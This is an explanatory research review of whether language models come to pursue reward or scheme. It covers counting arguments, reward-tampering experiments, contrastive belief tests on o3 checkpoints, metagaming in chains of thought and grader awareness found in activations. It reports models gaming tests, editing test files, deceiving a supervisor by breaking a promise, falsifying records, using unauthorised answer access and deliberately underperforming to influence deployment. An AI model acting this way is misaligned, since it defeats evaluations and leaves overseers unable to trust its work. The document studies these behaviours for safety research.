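High reward doesn't settle which motive an AI ends up with, partly because training doesn't find every behaviour that would earn it. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without various kinds of specification gaming that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. Their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text. An AI that is caught and penalised a few times early on for using one trick may also never discover a subtler version that would have worked. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution an AI learns can depend on the strategies it tries first.

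When several motives earn the same reward, training may favour the one that is simplest to represent. Reward-seeking and scheming are simple in that a single goal covers every task. A schemer's goal could be simpler still, since almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming. But a schemer also has to work out why scoring well serves its goal and watch for chances to act on that goal, which takes computation that could go towards the task.

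Carlsmith roughly compares the parameters a schemer saves by having a simpler goal with the computation it needs for extra reasoning. If a network with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up a millionth of the network. If the network can perform 10,000 steps of computation in sequence and a schemer needs ten of them to decide to play along, it uses a thousandth of its available steps. On these figures, the extra reasoning uses a larger share of the network's resources than a simpler goal saves. But parameters and computing steps may not matter equally, and a schemer might save effort by remembering its decision or reasoning in parallel. The extra reasoning might also disappear if it is never needed in training, leaving an AI that wants reward or influence for its own sake.

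The main argument for expecting schemers is that there are so many possible ones. An AI could scheme for paperclips, staples or almost anything else it wants in the long run, while the other motives that earn high reward are much more specific. Carlsmith doesn't think this alone shows that training will probably produce a schemer, because training might favour another type of motive. He gives more weight to a looser version of the argument, that the many ways of becoming a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously. He estimated about a 25% chance that the standard training methods of 2023 would produce a schemer if used on a goal-directed AI that understands its situation and is somewhat better than humans.

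Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn anything general. They take the example of a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems out of 100 million. There are 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer the remaining problems is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}.$$

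Almost all the solutions that fit a set of addition examples give wrong answers to nearly every new problem, yet trained networks do learn to add. Networks can also represent the bad solutions, since researchers have deliberately produced networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoids these solutions, so it doesn't select at random from all those that fit.

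This is a convincing objection to inferring probabilities from a bare count, but weaker evidence that schemers are unlikely. A network that adds correctly continues the pattern in its training data, unlike one that memorised the answers. But a reward-seeker, a schemer and an AI with the intended motive could all continue the pattern equally well on new tasks of the same kind, so we can't infer which motive training favours from the success of neural networks on such tasks.

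Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that an AI consists of a planner and a separate goal that the planner pursues. That idea makes it natural to count the goals the planner could be given. They regard goals as a way of summarising behaviour. This is an objection to counting goals, but not to the behavioral selection model, which defines motivations by the behaviour they predict.

Carlsmith himself stresses that selection can overcome the greater number of possible scheming goals. Even if there were $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every other goal, 100 training updates that each ruled out half of the remaining scheming goals would make up the difference. Such updates require situations in which schemers score worse. In the episode with the wrong tests, the schemer and the reward-seeker both scored 14, so repeating such episodes would not change the odds between them.

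The behavioral selection model also leaves out what happens when an AI thinks about its own goals. In a comment accompanying the essay's selection for wider attention, the editor called this an important omission because such reflection could be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. Redwood Research gives two reasons to think that a desire for reward might not survive this reflection. First, an AI that mostly wants reward in the current episode has little reason to preserve that desire, whereas even a weak long-term goal gives it a reason to preserve that goal. Second, the idea of reward may stop being useful once the AI considers situations very unlike training, such as having complete control of its own grading. If copies of an AI share a memory, conclusions that one copy reaches could spread to the others without further training.

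## What language models pursue: tests that separate reward from the task

Several motives can lead a model to earn the same reward, so researchers can't tell from its score which one it has. They have to put the model in a situation where those motives lead to different actions. Cheating on tests doesn't prove that a model is pursuing reward. A model that cheats gets the reward without doing the task, but it can cheat for reasons other than the reward.

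### What cheating shows

Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that passes ten tests, and can't find an honest solution. It could write code that recognises the ten inputs and returns the expected answers. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well with a solution nobody intended. It could instead edit the scoring program so that it always reports ten passes, which is reward tampering. Both terms describe what the agent does, not why. An agent that values reward for its own sake might game the tests, tamper with the scoring or do honest work, depending on which it expected to earn the most reward. An agent that only wanted to please its user might also hard-code the answers.

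In a 2022 essay, Turner argued that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal. Many readers took the cheating of language models as a refutation. In December 2025 he replied that people had misread the cheating because researchers use "reward hacking" both for specification gaming and for trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He argued that nearly all of the cheating was specification gaming, whereas his essay was about agents that pursue the reward signal itself.

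This is a fair defence of the essay, but it doesn't show that models are indifferent to reward. A reward-seeker would also game the tests if it had no access to the scoring program or expected people to notice a change to it. One would expect frequent gaming and rare tampering from several motives, including reward-seeking, which Turner thinks unlikely.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test with difficult or impossible tasks. The company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when run without its usual safeguards. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. So a developer can change this behaviour between versions, and reinforcement learning doesn't make it inevitable. A low rate is still weak evidence of a good motive, because a model that seeks reward will also stop cheating once it expects cheating to reduce its reward.

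### The tampering experiment and Turner's forecast

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained an Anthropic model on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it the chance to alter its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials, even though the function was obviously faulty.

Turner counts this as support for his view, and it is good evidence that this model didn't reliably choose reward. The low rate is stronger evidence because the earlier tasks had pushed the model towards tampering. But the experiment dates from 2024, and companies have since used far more reinforcement learning. The count also doesn't show why the model left the function alone in the other trials. It may have had no interest in reward or not recognised the opportunity.

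A model that reliably chose reward over its task, and also interfered with the reward process, would refute Turner's forecast about ordinary training. He would accept a published paper, a technical report from a major company or a credible replication as evidence. To refute his stricter forecast, which rules out mere imitation, researchers could repeat the result in a model trained without any text about AI, or show that the behaviour remained after they suppressed the network's stereotype of the badly behaved AI. A convincing analysis that traced the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone would also count.

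A model's own account of its reasons can't settle whether it is pursuing reward. Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Turner listed four things a model might mean when it writes that it should do something to get higher reward. It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating the way AIs talk in its training text, planning to use the reward for some other goal, or wanting the reward itself. He added that nobody yet knew how to test reliably why an AI had acted as it did.

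### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

One test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its beliefs about what the grader rewards influence what it does. They also count the scoring process in a later test, or a monitor that checks a model in use, as a grader, so reward-seeking in their sense is broader than the pursuit of reward in training.

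An obvious way to test whether a language model pursues reward or the task is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, though the model may not believe the statement or may think it is being tested. In one trial, a model decided to do what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that, so its choice alone would have made it look loyal to users.

Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the beliefs into the model. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, company memos and academic papers, that treated it as true, then trained the model to predict their text, much as it had originally learned from ordinary text. The documents described what people and institutions wanted but never how AI models behaved, so the model couldn't simply imitate behaviour it had read about.

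The first experiments used choices of programming style that don't affect whether a program works. A programmer can build a list in a single line, called a list comprehension, or item by item in a loop. One copy of the model learned from its documents that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the users'.

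The documents have to cover both parties because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In a preliminary experiment, Højmark and colleagues took a model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that EU law requires comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and wrote comprehensions, so its behaviour alone would have suggested that it cared about the EU.

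Let $R_1$ be the share of programs with comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the other party prefers loops, and $R_2$ the share when the preferences are the other way round. The measure is the log-odds gap:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive gap means the model leans towards the grader, and a gap of zero means swapping the preferences makes no difference. Log odds help because a share that is already close to 100% can rise by only a few percentage points. A rise from 50% to 75% triples the odds, as does a rise from 90% to 96.4%, so both give a gap of about 1.1. To avoid infinite values when a share is 0 or 100%, Højmark and colleagues in effect add one imaginary program of each kind before calculating the gap.

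### Checking the measure on models with known loyalties

A test of motives is hard to validate because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary model, so Højmark and colleagues made three models with known loyalties. They instructed gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, to act for the grader, for users or for OpenAI's leadership in tasks where the three wanted different things. They kept the runs in which the model did what its assigned party wanted, and had it rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this party appeared to be its own goal. Then, for each party, they trained a fresh copy of the model on the rewritten runs.

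On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three models. In the test that set the grader against users, for example, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two sets of beliefs. On three other kinds of coding task, the results were also mostly right, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on all three.

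Højmark and colleagues attribute the result to the user-pleasing model rather than the measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and separate checks showed that the user-pleasing model had learned its loyalty least well, although training had moved it in the right direction. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. It also means that the measure is more trustworthy for detecting changes in a model's loyalties than for determining its absolute loyalties. The three models also learned their loyalties from a few examples, so these loyalties may not resemble a motive that developed through long reinforcement learning.

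### The grader's growing influence on o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the measure to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used four checkpoints, versions of the model that OpenAI had saved at different points in a stage of reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. They compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which served as a control because it has little relevance to a coding model. With three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions for each pair, they trained 36 copies of each checkpoint.

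Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority it was compared with. The gap between authorities other than the grader stayed small and changed little. The increase was large on the short Python tasks and on a task that involved breaking a promise. For unknown reasons, it was smaller and sometimes absent on two others, one based on ethical dilemmas and the other on ordinary programming exercises.

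The increase might occur because later checkpoints absorb the documents better. The pairs without the grader only partly test this explanation. If a model gives users and leadership about equal weight, their preferences cancel out however well it has learned them, but better learning would still magnify any existing preference for the grader. Højmark and colleagues also looked separately at how well each checkpoint had absorbed the documents, how long it reasoned and several other possible causes, and none adequately explained the increase.

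Another version of the experiment tests honesty, because programming style is harmless. The model has a coding task that it can finish only with a certain tool, but to get the necessary permissions it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others had learned the reverse. Each percentage comes from about 300 runs, and the last two rows are calculated from the percentages above them.

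| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished and leadership wanted honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty and leadership wanted the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Log-odds gap | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Average share of runs in which it did what the grader wanted | 58% | 89% |

The late checkpoint's behaviour is hard to explain without reference to the grader. A model that aimed only to finish tasks would have broken the promise in both conditions, and one that aimed only to be honest would have kept it in both. A model that obeyed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. In one run, the model recalled the leadership's demand for honesty in its chain of thought, weighed it against how graders usually score such tasks, and then chose to deceive the supervisor. Højmark and colleagues picked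 that run as a striking example, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task. This would make sense if it already expected graders to reward finished tasks, as they mostly had during its training. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made it think more about keeping promises in both cases.

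The checkpoints differed in the same way in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to regulators. The early checkpoint's behaviour changed only a little with its beliefs about the grader, while the late one's changed a lot.

### Models that had learned to cheat

If the measure detects an interest in reward, it should be higher for models that have learned to cheat. Redwood Research supplied two such models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and one on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood had trained both on programming tasks in which any solution that passed the tests earned reward, and both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues had no part in this training and had not used these models to develop the measure.

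The table shows the percentage-point difference in the use of comprehensions between the two sets of beliefs, averaged over the three authorities set against the grader.

| | Original model | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

A difference of 33 points means gpt-oss-120b followed the grader in about two-thirds of runs on average, and 86 points means about 93%. These figures are for one style choice on the short Python tasks. The increase also appeared for the other style choices and on most of the other tasks, though Kimi's results on the promise task were too uncertain to show much. The measurements match Redwood's independent impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly.

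The documents did not mention changing test files. If the cheating models had learned only that trick, learning what a grader favors should not have changed how they build lists. It did, so they seem to have learned something more general about satisfying graders.

These models also show that specification gaming and tampering can be hard to tell apart. When tests decide the reward, a model that edits the test files changes part of the mechanism that computes the reward. Redwood's models therefore arguably meet the part of Turner's forecast that requires interference with the reward process. To fulfill the forecast, they would still have to choose reward over the task in varied situations. List comprehensions don't test that, because a program can do its job with or without them.

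The promise experiment comes closer to separating reward from the task. When the late o3 checkpoint believed that the grader wanted honesty, it kept its promise in 91% of runs and so gave up the means of finishing its task. Taken literally, that is a choice of reward without the task, but a model might keep a promise for many reasons. The experiment also covers only one kind of situation, and the checkpoint didn't interfere with the grading. Højmark and colleagues also describe a test in which a user asks for an odd number while data attached to the request indicates that the grader rewards even ones. In one example, a late checkpoint chose to satisfy the grader instead of the user. On their tests designed to expose reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42% of runs. This evidence doesn't refute Turner's forecast, although the late checkpoint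 looks much more like a reward optimiser than the 2024 model did.

### Wanting reward and using it

Højmark and colleagues state that their measure can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to another end. A schemer trying to protect its goals from further training also has reason to do what the grader rewards. As long as the grader is present, both models respond in the same way to a new belief about the grader.

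A third possibility is that the model treats the grader as evidence of what its developers want. The experiment was designed to exclude this by telling the model that OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. But OpenAI builds the grader, and people often judge a company's real priorities by what it pays for rather than by what its executives announce. A model might reason the same way, and so try to do what its developers want but be mistaken about what that is. An experimenter could test for this by teaching the model that the grader has a fault that OpenAI regrets and hasn't yet repaired. A model that aimed only to serve OpenAI would then have no reason to follow the grader.

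The measure also has practical limits. It compares only the authorities that the experimenters included, so something they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could influence o3 more than the grader does. Most of the tasks were short and simple. The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked, so a low reading on a new model might mean only that training on the documents hadn't worked.

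Each reported rate also comes from a single round of training on the documents. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one such round five times, the results stayed within six percentage points of each other, a small spread compared with a difference of 78 points. But the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so the true variation is probably larger.

It is also unclear what such models are trying to satisfy. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that cared only about the automatic score would have had no reason to lower it. This one seems to have cared about how anyone checking its work would judge it, or about what would happen to it if they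 were suspicious.

### What o3 wrote about its graders

OpenAI had already noticed a change in o3's chain of thought. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines the same stage of training. The paper borrows the term "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In a model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model has been given.

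Such reasoning became more common during training, in tests of both alignment and ability. The model also searched more often for a grader it assumed existed. In a test about falsifying records, reasoning about oversight increased steadily even though the total amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant.

A model can reason about how people will judge its work without wanting to satisfy them, and it can ignore its conclusion when it acts. In one test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found much more reasoning about rewards and oversight by the end of training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. They found no sign of the villainous character that some models adopt after researchers train them on bad behaviour, and they observed a very low rate of successful cheating in the training tasks.

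The reasoning can also lead to good behaviour. In one example, the model is instructed not to use code for its calculations. It considers using code anyway, reflects that someone may be able to see this, and decides to obey. This is what its developers wanted, but it gives them little confidence that the model would obey when it thinks nobody is looking.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the released version of OpenAI's o3 with the last checkpoint before its safety training, and found a different pattern in each of three tests.

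| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| A programming task that can't be done, where the model may falsely claim success | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| A quiz where a high score would keep the model from being deployed | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Records over a legal limit, which the model may falsify | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

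The apparent complete success in the last row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to be honest about records, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. This kind of reasoning more than doubled in the quiz, which is evidence against any general claim that safety training removes it. In ordinary use, manual checks confirmed it in only about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures come from different models and include only what the models put into words.

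### Two objections to the metagaming study

One critic objects that the definition of metagaming depends on the task author's intentions, which the model can't see. Two people could write the same programming task, one regarding grading as no part of it and the other expecting the model to consider how its work will be judged, as a sensible exam candidate would. The same reasoning would be metagaming in the first case and diligence in the second, and the model would have to think about the author's intentions to tell which it was. One of the researchers accepted that the concept needs a better definition, but pointed to cases in which the model worried about monitors that weren't mentioned in the task.

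The objection is strong against treating all such reasoning as a fault, but the study doesn't do that. It matters much less for the belief experiment, which doesn't depend on how anyone classifies a chain of thought. The two copies differ only in what they have learned about the preferences of the grader and its rival, and they behave differently.

The critic also questions how far test results generalise. The evaluation organisation METR recorded more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but the critic used that model almost every day and hardly ever saw it cheat. A model that always looked for a grader to satisfy would be nearly useless for a conversation about software design, where no grader exists. The critic suggests that models pursue reward in situations that look like graded exercises, and that most of their annoying behaviour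 elsewhere is habit. For example, a model trying to please a user would drop a phrase when asked, but a model may keep using one that graders once liked, even after agreeing that it is irritating.

Some users, however, see models cheat fairly often in everyday programming, especially when a model works alone for hours on a difficult task. Both sets of observations may be accurate, because long unsupervised work resembles training more closely than a conversation does. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some situations and not others. Their results show that habit can't fully explain the behavior in the situations they tested, because a fixed habit wouldn't change when the model's beliefs about the grader changed.

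### Signs of grader awareness inside the network

If models can keep thinking about graders after they stop writing about them, researchers have to look inside the network to detect it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes using a tool that translates activations, the large sets of numbers a network produces as it processes text, into short English descriptions. Researchers applied the tool at 50 random points in the model's output from each training episode and had another Claude model judge whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader.

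In some of the coding tasks, the descriptions often indicated that the model was aware of being graded, although its written reasoning gave no hint of it. Most of this awareness was passive, as if the model had only noticed that someone would grade its work. Sometimes the descriptions suggested that it was choosing its actions to suit the grader. This happened almost exclusively in tasks where Anthropic had already judged that a model could exploit the grader. Both kinds of awareness increased during training, though the passive kind increased more. A separate monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged far fewer episodes.

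The tool's descriptions of what a model is thinking are not reliable, and Anthropic warns that the tool can invent things. As a check, researchers recorded the activations produced by sentences stating that the assistant was writing code in training and would be graded. The model's activations resembled these more closely in the episodes where the tool had found grader awareness. Another common method for finding concepts in a network did not detect grader awareness, which Anthropic attributes to shortcomings of the method.

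Anthropic also tested whether the awareness affected behaviour by suppressing the corresponding activations. The model then showed fewer of the habits of style and presentation that its graders encouraged, so the awareness did help to produce some rewarded behaviour. The effects Anthropic found were mostly superficial, though, and the suppression caused no serious increase in bad behaviour. The same activations were weaker in ordinary use than in the vulnerable training tasks. The version tested differed from the released model in important ways, so these results are better evidence that training can produce grader awareness than of how much the released model has.

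Anthropic found something similar in Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, the model's activations indicated awareness of grading in about 5% of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled, even when neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model could tell real usage data from artificial recreations 79% of the time, compared with 68% for its predecessor. A model that can do this may behave differently in a test of its motives than in ordinary use.

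*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the further problem that the models judging Opus 4.8's behaviour came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The work on Fable and Mythos has a similar weakness, because a Claude model decided which descriptions showed awareness of a grader. The comparison with activations from known sentences helps because it doesn't rely on that judgement alone.

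### Deliberately low scores

Some models deliberately score lower than they could. In the quiz where a high score would keep o3 from being deployed, the misaligned action was to answer badly on purpose, and the released model did so in about 11% of runs. A model that pursued only a high quiz score would have answered as well as it could.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that in those runs the released model seems to have been motivated at least partly by what a high quiz score would mean for its deployment or its abilities, rather than by the score alone.

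But a model can also fail a quiz to please a grader. In one run before its safety training, o3 concluded that the real test was whether it was cunning enough to fail deliberately, and it answered badly to show that it was. Further experiments didn't establish whether this reasoning caused the low score.

The method of opposite beliefs could help narrow this down. One copy of the model could learn that graders penalise deliberate failure, and another that they approve of it. If only the second copy kept failing deliberately, the model's expectations about graders would explain much of the behaviour, but they would be a much less likely explanation if both copies did so equally often.
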